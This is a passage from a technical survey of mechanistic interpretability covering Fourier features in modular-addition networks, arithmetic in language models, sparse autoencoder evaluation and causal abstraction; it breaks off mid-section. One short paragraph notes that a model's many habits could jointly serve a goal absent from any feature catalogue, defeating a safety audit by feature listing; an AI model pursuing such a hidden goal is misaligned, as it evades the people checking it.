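Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, the modulus. On a 12-hour clock, for example, 9 plus 5 is 2. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to do this with modulus 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network first memorised those pairs and became accurate on the rest only after about 10,000 passes through them, a delayed improvement known as grokking.

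One of the network's 512 neurons follows frequency 42. In a simplified version that depends on only one input and peaks at 0, the inputs that activate it most are 0, then 35 and 78, then 43 and 70, then 8 and 105. All seven fit one rule, because multiplying any of them by 42 gives a number within 3 of a multiple of 113. But someone who labels neurons by their top examples would probably call this neuron polysemantic.

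The network relied on five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. For 433 of the neurons (84.6%), a formula built from the sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in activation.

### Adding by rotation

With $w_k = 2\pi k/p$, the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found works like this:

1. Turn $a$ into the pair $\cos(w_k a), \sin(w_k a)$, which is a point on a circle, and do the same for $b$.
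2. Combine the two points into $\cos(w_k(a+b))$ and $\sin(w_k(a+b))$, using the identity $\cos(x+y) = \cos x\cos y - \sin x\sin y$ and its counterpart for sines.
3. Give each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$, which is highest when $c$ is the correct remainder.
4. Add up the scores from all the key frequencies.

With modulus 5 and frequency 1, each step is 72 degrees, so $a=3$ is at 216 degrees and $b=4$ is at 288. The two angles add up to 504 degrees, which is one full turn plus 144, the position of 2.

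| Possible answer | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores 1.00 and the next-best answers, its neighbours 1 and 3, score 0.31. At frequency 2 each step is 144 degrees, which moves those neighbours far from the right answer and brings 0 and 4 closer. The right answer scores 1.00 at both frequencies, but no other answer scores well at both.

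The effect is stronger with modulus 113. If the network uses one frequency, the right answer scores 1 and its best rivals score 0.998, so a little noise could reverse the order. If it weights the five key frequencies equally, the scores are 5.00 and 2.59. Using all 56 frequencies would make them 56 and −0.5, but the network does not need most of those frequencies, and its training penalised large weights.

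### Testing the frequencies by removal

A weighted sum of the predicted scores at the five frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Nanda and colleagues also looked at the ten directions through which the neurons affect the logits, one for the sine and one for the cosine of each frequency. Along each direction, the predicted function of $a+b$ explained 93.2 to 98.2% of the variance in the neurons' activations.

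The ablations are better evidence that the network uses these waves. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing everything except the five cut the loss, which was already almost zero, by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the activations raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers equal probability.

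These tests leave a gap at step 2, because they show that the neurons contain the combined waves but not how each neuron helps to produce them. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, worked this out for a simpler network without attention. Each neuron adds a wave in $a$ to the same wave in $b$ and applies a rectifier. Replacing the rectifier with squaring after training left the accuracy at 100%, so they analysed the squared version. A neuron with phase $\varphi$ and frequency $w$ then adds to the score of answer $c$ an amount proportional to

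$$\cos^2\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\left[\cos(w(a+b-c)) + 2\cos(wc+2\varphi) + \cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)\right].$$

The first term in the brackets is the score that the algorithm needs. The other two depend on the neuron's phase and cancel out over a group of neurons with evenly spread phases. A single neuron's contribution is therefore mostly noise, even though a frequency and a phase describe the neuron almost perfectly.

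The factor in front of the brackets doesn't cancel. In the modulus-5 example, it is 0.65 at frequency 1 and 0.10 at frequency 2, so the right answer still has the highest total, at 0.75, compared with 0.125 for 1 and 3 and −0.5 for 0 and 4. The extra score for 1 and 3 is a side effect of the squaring, which adds to the score of each input's double (3 + 3 leaves a remainder of 1, and 4 + 4 leaves 3).

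### Why each neuron ends up with one frequency

A neuron's random starting weights contain a little of every frequency. A proof by He and colleagues shows that these frequencies grow side by side during training. Each frequency's growth rate depends on how large it already is and how well its phases in the neuron's incoming and outgoing weights line up. They line up when the outgoing phase is twice the incoming one. A frequency that starts out large and well aligned grows faster and faster until it dominates the neuron. The proof assumes small starting weights and neurons that square their input, but He and colleagues saw the same one-frequency pattern in networks with rectifiers.

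A neuron's frequency is therefore largely a matter of chance, so "frequency 42" describes a neuron only in one particular network. The key frequencies also changed from run to run in Nguyen (2026), *The Discrete-Log Clock*, which studies modular multiplication.

Researchers disagree about how much else varies. Nguyen recounts that Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm described above the "Clock" in 2023 and found that some networks learn a different one, the "Pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats the known solutions as versions of one scheme, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, remainders can identify a number. For example, 3 is the only number from 0 to 9 that is odd and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each frequency rules out some answers, and together they leave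 only the right one. The Clock and the Pizza can count as one algorithm or two, depending on how much detail the description includes.

*Assign and Add* (2026) found a neuron that almost perfectly matched a wave of frequency 11 from a solution Gromov had already constructed on paper. The neuron was in a network trained on a more complicated arithmetic task.

### Periods in general language models

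Ordinary addition doesn't wrap around, so there is no obvious reason for a language model to use waves for it. But the last digit of a number repeats every ten steps, and whether it is even repeats every two. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, finetuned GPT-2-XL on sums of numbers up to 260, which it then got right 99.7% of the time. They treated the possible answers as one long cycle and found strong waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. They then removed either the slow waves or the fast ones (periods of about 10 or less) from the outputs of different parts of the model:

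| Waves removed | From attention | From feed-forward blocks | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

Without low-frequency components in the feed-forward blocks, the model tended to be off by 10, 50 or 100 but still got the last digit right. Without high-frequency components in attention, its errors were smaller than 6. So the low-frequency components give the approximate size of the answer, and the high-frequency ones give the last digit. The errors are good evidence for this because they match what each kind of component should contribute, whereas a drop in accuracy alone would show only that the components matter.

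Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three models represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. For one of these models, GPT-J, they approximated the inputs of 4,587 important neurons using waves with the same periods. When they replaced the real values with these approximations and used averages for all other neurons, the model kept about 75% of the performance it had with the real values. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect on the model, so the formula can't fit just any data. They could not isolate the step that combines the helices of the two numbers being added.

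A wave that shows up in Fourier analysis isn't always useful to the model. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because people like round numbers. They also trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's number vectors had a stronger period-10 wave than the transformer's, but a simple classifier did no better than chance at recovering the last digit from them.

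Their proof that this can happen uses a construction like this one, which represents each number below 100 by its last digit plus $B$ times its tens digit. If $B$ is 0.01, 37 becomes 7.03, and all numbers ending in 7 lie close together. If $B$ is 1, both 37 and 46 become 10, so their last digits can't be recovered. The wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases. A spectrum can therefore suggest what a layer represents, but showing that the model uses it requires an intervention.

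### August plus six is fourteen

Months are a natural test because language models represent them in a circle. One would expect a model to answer "what month is six months after August?" by moving six steps around that circle, with a period of 12.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found that Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding numbers and then converting the result. For "six months after August", it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. The addition uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10, whether the question is about months, weekdays or hours. When the researchers transplanted the relevant part of the model's state from a month question into an ordinary sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Some mistakes come from the conversion step. When the model gave the wrong month for "twenty months after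 October", for instance, the transplant often showed that it had correctly reached 30 and then failed to convert it.

The addition depends heavily on 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons in that block. Zeroing them reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while zeroing the rest of the block reduced it only to 86%. Two of the 28 deal with whether the sum is odd or even. Without them, the model shifted probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, as expected from their label.

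The circle of months exists in the model, but the model doesn't use it for this step. A researcher who had looked only for period 12 would have found the circle and might well have concluded that the model rotates it. A hypothesis based on the structure of a task can be wrong if the model has learned a more general method.

### Gated layers can hide the waves

Each of those 28 gated neurons multiplies two weighted sums, which gives the kind of product that step 2 of the algorithm requires. On the cyclic questions, about 17 of the neurons had one sum that responded to the starting month, day or hour and another that responded to the number of steps to add.

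Gating can also make the pattern harder to find. In *Sparsity Moves Computation*, Smithline and Mascioli (2026) trained small transformers on addition modulo 113 and measured how much of each neuron's spectrum belonged to its strongest frequency.

| Feed-forward design | Without gating | With gating |
|---|---|---|
| One block | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Mixture of experts | 0.48 | 0.16 |

All four versions reached about 100% accuracy. The scores in the first row varied a lot across the five training runs, with standard deviations of 0.13 and 0.12, so the difference between them could partly be due to chance. The mixture-of-experts comparison is much clearer.

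The gated networks still contained waves, since their principal components, the combinations of neurons that vary most, followed single frequencies. Smithline and Mascioli also describe a way to look for waves directly in the weights. It multiplies the weights into and out of the gated neurons to get a table of how each pair of inputs jointly affects the output, then takes the spectrum of that table's main patterns. The method is approximate because it ignores the gate's nonlinearity.

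If a gated neuron has no clear frequency, the layer may still have learned the wave algorithm, with each wave spread over many neurons. Gating doesn't always obscure a neuron's frequency, since Feucht and colleagues found gated neurons in Llama with clear frequencies. But they chose neurons whose outputs strongly affect the part of the model's state that holds the sum, and such neurons may have clearer frequencies than most.

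### Where the meaning comes from

Activation Spectroscopy could show that a set such as {436, 700, 744} matters, but not what it stands for. In contrast, researchers can tell from a frequency what a neuron responds to, because they already know what the plot's horizontal axis means. A neuron with period 2, for example, responds to whether the input is odd or even. Frequency 42 on a cycle of 113 has no everyday name, but it still predicts the neuron's response to untested inputs.

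Finding a neuron's meaning depends on putting the inputs in the right order, as with the shuffled pixels in the first section. When Nguyen analysed a network trained to multiply modulo 113, none of its 512 neurons had more than 85% of its spectrum at one frequency. After he reordered the inputs, 496 of them did.

The new order comes from the mathematics of the task. With modulus 5, the powers of 2 run through 1, 2, 4 and 3 before they repeat, so each number can take its exponent as a label, which gives 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Multiplying numbers then means adding their exponents on a cycle of four. For example, 2 times 3 is 6, which leaves a remainder of 1. The exponents of 2 and 3 are 1 and 3, which add up to 4 and wrap around to 0, the exponent of 1. Nguyen did the same with powers of 3 and a cycle of 112. Earlier researchers had used the ordinary order and concluded that the network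 needed every frequency.

Neurons that look uninterpretable may make sense once the inputs are put in a better order. But there are so many ways to order 112 inputs that a search would find one that makes almost any single neuron look smooth. Nguyen's result is convincing because he took the order from the task rather than from the neurons, and the same order made nearly all of them look smooth.

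### Tasks without a known symmetry

Most of what a language model does, such as handling sarcasm, has no such mathematical structure. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms elegant but specific to modular addition, and extends the approach to other operations with a known group structure (a precise set of rules for combining elements). Even within modular arithmetic, *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that some operations have no known exact algorithm to compare a network with.

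A weaker substitute is to know which inputs should count as equivalent. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) uses the Fourier fraction, the share of a neuron's variation that remains after averaging its activation over all pairs with the same sum. This requires knowing that 3 + 4 and 2 + 5 should be treated alike, but no list of frequencies. One could similarly average a neuron's activation over paraphrases or translations of the same sentence. A high score would show that the neuron ignores the wording, but not which part of the meaning it responds to.

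Another option is to look for regularities in the training data. Fu and colleagues trained small models on addition in other number systems. In base 15, the models' number vectors made it easy to read off remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10. Someone who knew only the base used in the training data could have predicted those periods. They also cite work that traces the circle of months to a symmetry in how often words occur together. Text may contain other such regularities that nobody has noticed, but the month experiment shows why a researcher would still have to intervene on the model to find out whether it uses them.

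## Learned directions as units of meaning

When a task has no known structure that Fourier analysis can exploit, researchers need a way to search a layer without a hypothesis. The most popular method is to train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to express the layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Directions are a natural unit to look for if the layer is in superposition, and they also suit the residual stream, which has no privileged basis.

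### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

Let $h$ be the activation vector of the layer on one token. A basic sparse autoencoder computes

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The first formula is the encoder, which gives one coefficient for each learned direction and sets the negative ones to zero. The second is the decoder. It multiplies each direction, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, by its coefficient and adds up the results. Training adjusts both parts to minimise the average of

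$$\lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j.$$

The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the reconstruction loss on the left discourages sparse codes that don't preserve the original activation, and the penalty on the right discourages using many small coefficients on every example. Implementations often keep every direction at length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by making the directions longer and the coefficients smaller.

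Suppose training has found the three directions of the earlier triangle, (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The encoder uses the same numbers, there are no biases, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. For the activation vector (−0.5, 0.87), the encoder's sums are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, so the coefficients are 0, 1 and 0. The decoder returns (−0.5, 0.87) exactly, so the loss is just the penalty of 0.1. A coefficient of 0.95 would give a slightly lower loss, because it adds 0.0025 to the reconstruction loss but reduces the penalty by 0.005. The penalty therefore makes coefficients a little too small.

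Newer variants avoid this by changing the sparsity rule. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coefficients for each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch of tokens instead, so some tokens can have more active directions than others. JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each direction. In most variants, coefficients can't be negative, so a feature with two opposite ends needs two directions. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites a finding that trained autoencoders often contain such opposing pairs.

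### From a direction to a label

A learned direction is a list of numbers, so researchers still have to work out what it means. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) describe a typical method. They collect up to 15 passages on which the direction's coefficient is highest and ask a language model for a label describing what the passages have in common. As in the detection test for neurons, a judge model then uses the label to predict which of 100 new passages activate the direction (half of them do). The share it gets right is the direction's automated interpretability score.

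A label can score well even if it misses half of a direction's meaning. Suppose a direction fires equally often on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, but its label mentions only Socrates. The judge would get 25 of the 50 activating passages and all 50 others right, for a score of 0.75. The test can be even weaker if the passages are a random sample of text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) points out that such a sample may contain neither trigger, and then the judge can be right every time by predicting that the direction never fires. A low score is also ambiguous, because *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) notes that it could come from a bad label or from a direction that has no clear meaning.

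Strictly speaking, a direction's label describes the set of inputs that activate it rather than the direction itself, as Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. Raising the encoder's threshold shrinks this set without changing the direction. With TopK, the set also depends on the other directions, because TopK sets a direction's activation to zero if $k$ others score higher, even when its own score is positive.

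### Four premises

The case for explaining a network with these directions has four premises:

1. The network represents each feature as a direction.
2. Only a few features are active at once.
3. The autoencoder's training recovers the network's own features.
4. Each feature has one meaning that a person can state.

Lewis Smith, who worked on sparse autoencoders at Google DeepMind, gave the name "strong feature hypothesis" to the view that everything a network computes works this way. If that is true, a large enough catalogue of labelled directions would completely describe the network. If the premises are true of only some features, the catalogue would still be useful but incomplete.

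The first premise is clearly true of some features. In the earlier example, amplifying a single unit moved a model's output towards war. But the premise isn't true of all features, because some models represent months and numbers as circles, and a circle needs at least two directions.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove a more general limit. One direction with a threshold divides the space of activations along a flat boundary, so it can separate a concept from everything else only if the convex hull of the concept's examples (the smallest region without dents or holes that contains them) doesn't touch the convex hull of all other examples. If a layer represents temperature along a line, one direction can't separate "lukewarm" because it lies between cold and hot. Two directions together can, one for "warmer than cold" and one for "cooler than hot".

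Days of the week arranged on a circle pass the test, because a straight line can separate any one day from the other six. An autoencoder could therefore give each day its own direction, and all seven directions would get good labels, but no label would show that the days form a circle.

One result seems to support the second premise well. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 directions on a middle layer of GPT-2. With only 64 directions active per token, the reconstructions captured 89% of the variance in the activations.

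A sparse autoencoder's sparsity rule produces sparse codes whether or not the network has sparse features, and a fairly good sparse code is easy to get. Korznikov and colleagues fixed all the directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. With about 160 directions active per token, it captured 58% of the variance in a Gemma model's activations. A fully trained autoencoder captured 85%, so learning the directions accounted for the 27-point difference.

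### Recovering features that are known in advance

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues tested the third premise on artificial data. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and made each activation vector by adding up about 20 of them. The autoencoders had the right number of directions and the right sparsity, which nobody would know for a real network. They counted a feature as recovered if some learned direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle).

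| Sparsity rule | All features equally common | Some features much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% recovered | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |

Matryoshka autoencoders nest smaller sets of directions inside larger ones. In the second test, all four captured about 71% of the variance, but the features they recovered were almost all among the most common, so good reconstruction is poor evidence that the features have been recovered. TopK's success in the first test shows that the data contained enough information to find the features, so the other three failed there because of how they learn. The test may be harder than reality, since nobody knows whether real layers hold 32 times as many features as dimensions. But the artificial features were independent of each other, which makes them easier to separate.

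TopK is sensitive to its settings too. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, cites another artificial test in which TopK's recovery rate fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when $k$ rose from 20 to 50.

Features that occur together cause a different problem, because the sparsest code may not use the layer's true directions. Suppose a layer represents "red" as (1, 0) and "circle" as (0, 1), so a red circle is (1, 1). The two true directions need coefficients that add up to 2, while a single direction for "red circle" needs a coefficient of only 1.41. If red circles are common and the autoencoder has a spare direction, training can favor learning the combination. *From Approximation to Emergence* points out that if red things are always circles in the data, no method based only on reconstruction can reliably separate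 the two features.

A direction for a narrow concept, such as greyhounds, may come to include what the direction for a broader concept, such as dogs, represents. The "dog" direction can then stay at zero on pictures of greyhounds, an effect researchers call absorption. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that an inactive direction therefore doesn't show that the information is absent.

### Same data, different seed

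If training recovers the network's own features, two runs that differ only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on the same GPT-2 activations, in the same order. They counted a direction as reappearing in another run if that run had a direction whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. Stable directions reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable ones in at most 5%.

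| Sparsity rule | Active per token | Variance captured | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

About half of the directions in the main setting are very reproducible, and a tenth are close to unique to their run. With more training, the share of unstable directions levelled off at about 8%. A cosine similarity of 0.7, which is an angle of about 45 degrees, hardly ever happens by chance in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, because two random directions are nearly always close to a right angle.

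In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that matched directions also fire on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90. They trained TopK autoencoders, in which $k$ is the number of active directions, on a small Pythia model. About 64% of directions recurred in all three runs when $k$ was 64, 56% when it was 128 and 3% when it was 256. At 256, most directions had stopped firing altogether, and only about 16% of the rest recurred. The layer has 512 coordinates, so a code with 256 active directions is hardly sparse, and many different sets of directions can probably reconstruct the layer about equally well. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier result for Llama 3 8B, in which two runs shared only 30% of their features.

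The unstable directions matter less than their number suggests. Gerasimov and colleagues removed either some stable directions or four times as many unstable ones, because unstable ones fire less often. Removing the stable directions did much more damage to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable directions and 11.3% of the labels for stable ones. Labels for stable directions more often described phrases and broader meanings.

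Together, the unstable directions covered much the same region of activation space in every run, but each run divided it up differently. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in one plane. Directions for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. When features share a plane like this, the plane may be a better unit of explanation than any single direction in it.

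Reproducibility is necessary for the third premise but doesn't prove it. Every run could make the same mistake, such as learning one direction for "red circle" instead of separate directions for "red" and "circle". Even runs with similar directions can give the same input different coefficients, according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*.

### How much random directions can do

Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained autoencoders with partly random ones on four standard tests. In the probing test, a simple classifier must detect a concept, such as a text's sentiment, from one direction. In the editing test, changing a few coefficients should switch the model's answer for Paris's country to Japan without changing its answer for the language spoken there.

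| Test | Fully trained | Random baselines |
|---|---|---|
| Variance captured | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing accuracy | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

These numbers are less damaging than they look, because most of the closest matches came from a baseline that was partly trained. Its directions started at random but could move during training, as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting point. That allows a turn of up to 37 degrees, so up to 36% of a direction's squared length could be learned. When the directions couldn't move at all, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62.

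That version still had a trained encoder, which determines the inputs on which each direction fires. Labels come from those inputs, so this version's labels could describe something learned. A third version, with random encoder weights and a trained decoder, is a better test of labels. Only about 30% of its directions scored above 0.7 for interpretability, but its probing accuracy was 0.65, close to the 0.70 of the fully trained version at the same sparsity. With 73,728 directions to choose from, one will probably correlate with almost any concept.

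So the third premise is at best partly true, and the standard tests can't show how much of it is true. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not as a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

### Labels for a network that has learned nothing

Good labels don't settle the matter either. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. Some copies used the models' weights from before training, and others used random numbers with the same average and spread as the trained weights. The autoencoders kept 32 directions active per token. A Llama model labeled 100 directions from each autoencoder, then used each label to judge whether highlighted words in a passage activated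 the direction. Guessing would score 0.5.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The labels scored much lower, close to 0.5, in a control that replaced each word's vector with new random noise every time the word entered the trained model. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones.

The labels for the random networks could still be accurate. One direction fired on the word "tasks", another on "small" and a third on "Stark", whether in Starkville or Tony Stark. A network with random weights still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so an autoencoder can find a direction for that word. The label is then true of the text but describes nothing the network has learned. A direction can therefore satisfy the fourth premise even if the network doesn't use it.

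The trained and random networks differed in how many different words activated a direction. In the random networks, most directions fired on one or a few words at every depth. In the trained networks, directions in later layers fired on a wider range of words, and some of these still had accurate labels. Gerasimov and colleagues also told the two kinds of network apart by checking whether the same directions reappeared with a different seed. In a GPT-2 with random weights, few did, although automated labels could still score well.

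### One meaning per direction

Interpretability scores are usually averages over a random sample of directions, though some directions are active far more than others. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of autoencoders and found that the ten most frequently firing directions typically made up 7.8% of the total activation on an input, and in some cases over 30%. A random sample of 200 from 16,384 directions would include at least one of those ten only about one time in nine. The directions with the largest shares of activation were less interpretable and more often near-copies of each other. An autoencoder can therefore score well on average even if the directions that contribute most to its reconstructions have no single clear meaning.

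Judging directions is even harder in vision models, where there are no words to highlight. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divided images into patches and had a captioning model describe each one. A language model inferred a direction's label from the captions and activations of five images, then used the label to predict the activations on five more images that strongly activate the direction and five random ones. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. The researchers checked this approach in a user study.

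They compared this score with six standard measures, including reconstruction quality, sparsity and how similar the directions are to each other. The measures correlated neither with the new score nor with one another. Some of them measure different things, so they needn't agree perfectly. But training optimises reconstruction and sparsity, and these results suggest that improving either doesn't make the directions easier to understand. The new score also has a weakness, since a direction for a texture that the captions never mention would score badly however clear it was.

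As with neurons, how many meanings a direction seems to have depends partly on who labels it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues allow that a direction may have a single meaning that people have no word for.

### Knowledge without a feature

Smith's main objection to the strong feature hypothesis is that a network may represent something tacitly, with no single feature for it. The idea comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. When a chess program selects one move over another after searching through thousands of positions, there are good reasons for the choice, but they may not be stored anywhere in the program. Similarly, a network could move knights correctly without a feature for the rule, because many small circuits together produce the right moves. An autoencoder can find only what the activations contain explicitly, so it would miss such a rule even if its training worked perfectly.

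Smith also argues that some explicit features may have no meaning in terms of inputs. For example, a counter that records how many times a program has repeated a step is simple and useful, but someone who looked only at the texts that activate it would struggle to label it.

One reader replied that current techniques can't distinguish a network that lacks a feature from one that has features people don't understand, because in both cases researchers would see behaviour that none of the labelled directions explain. That is a fair point about the evidence, but it doesn't help the strong feature hypothesis, since a catalogue of labels would be incomplete either way. A mechanism that clearly does a job in the network without working through directions would support Smith's view. The circles are close to being such a mechanism, although defenders of the hypothesis can always widen the definition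 of "feature" to include them.

The objection matters most for the plan to make a model safe by listing all its features and checking for dangerous ones. A model's many separate habits could together serve a goal that has no entry in the list, much as animals behave in ways that spread their genes without knowing it.

### Where learned directions are useful

A direction can be useful even if the network doesn't treat it as a unit. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude from their survey that recovery, interpretability, faithfulness to the network's computation and practical usefulness need separate tests, because success at one doesn't imply success at another. Recovery depends on the sparsity rule, the training data and the shape of the features. A label has to distinguish inputs that activate the direction from similar inputs that don't. Usefulness depends on the task and on what the direction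 is compared with.

A researcher can also find a direction for steering a model without an autoencoder, by taking the average activation on texts with some property and subtracting the average on texts without it. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite a test of steering Llama-3.1-8B to answer in a chosen language. This simpler method scored 84.5, and a similar method that used autoencoder directions scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, which may explain part of the gap.

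Other comparisons disagree. *Methodological disaster zone* (2026), a page about a song on the dispute, names a paper and a reply to it. Judging by their titles, the paper reports that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders at steering, and the reply reports that sparse autoencoders can beat those baselines. Similarly, in detection, some classifiers built on learned directions did better than those built on the original activations, but their advantage shrank when researchers used a better classifier on the original activations.

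When testing what a direction does, one has to avoid the damage that an imperfect reconstruction causes. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend changing only the chosen coefficients and keeping the rest of the activation vector, including the part the autoencoder failed to reconstruct:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z).$$

If the model's answer then changes, the edit caused the change, which is enough for someone who only wants to control the model. But this doesn't show that the model normally reaches its answers that way, because the edit may work through a mechanism the model doesn't otherwise use.

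Learned directions have had some practical successes. In one project that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe, researchers removed the directions associated with particular languages from a text-search system so that it could more easily match a query with documents in other languages. The directions are probably most useful for exploration, because the simple methods require a researcher to name a property first. Someone puzzled by a model's answer can look through the labels of the active directions for a possible cause, such as an unexpected association with a place or a profession. They can then test that idea on the original activations, so a bad label may waste some time but needn't lead to a false conclusion.

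## Matching subspaces to a hypothesised variable

A researcher can write a simple algorithm that could solve the task, name its intermediate results, and look for the part of a hidden layer that plays the role of each one. That part is usually a subspace, meaning all the combinations of a few directions. Because the researcher chose the variable before searching, the subspace doesn't need to be interpreted afterwards, unlike the thousands of directions a sparse autoencoder finds. However, a powerful enough search will find the variable whether or not the network uses it.

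### The interchange test

Suppose a network takes two pairs of items as input and must output yes if the items match in both pairs or in neither, and no otherwise. The correct output is yes for (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D), but no for (A, B, C, C). An obvious algorithm computes two intermediate variables, "left" (whether the first pair matches) and "right" (whether the second does), and outputs yes if they are equal.

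Correct answers don't show that the network works this way, so the researcher runs an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input, the base.
2. Run it on another input, the source.
3. Copy the part that supposedly holds "left" from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers finish.
4. Do the same with "left" in the algorithm, and check that the two answers agree.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a small hand-built network, and an adapted version shows how this works. Each item is 0 or 1. The four neurons in the first layer compute the positive parts of $x_1-x_2$, $x_2-x_1$, $x_3-x_4$ and $x_4-x_3$. The first two add up to $d_1$, which is 0 if the first pair matches and 1 if it doesn't. The other two add up to $d_2$, defined likewise for the second pair. The later layers compute $|d_1-d_2|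 - 0.99(d_1+d_2)$ and output yes if the result is at most 0.

| Run | Input | First layer | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.01 | no |
| Source | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no |
| Base with the source's first two neurons | | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | yes |

The algorithm also changes its answer to yes, because "left" is true in the source and "right" is true in the base. Both original answers were no, so the new answer can't have been copied from the source with the activations.

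Copying only the first neuron doesn't always work. If the base is (0, 1, 1, 1), the second neuron is the active one, so the answer stays no when it should become yes. The two neurons therefore represent "left" together.

The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if every intervention on the matched parts has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the algorithm. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) develop the formal theory, which also covers sparse autoencoders and steering. Trained networks rarely match an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report interchange accuracy, the share of base and source pairs on which the network and the algorithm give the same answer after the intervention. With two equally common answers, guessing would score about 50%. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that several algorithms can match the same network, so even a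 perfect score doesn't rule out other algorithms.

### Learning a rotation

In a trained network, the variable may not correspond to any particular neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that computes the AND of two inputs. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and the network outputs true if the activations of the two hidden neurons add up to more than 1.8.

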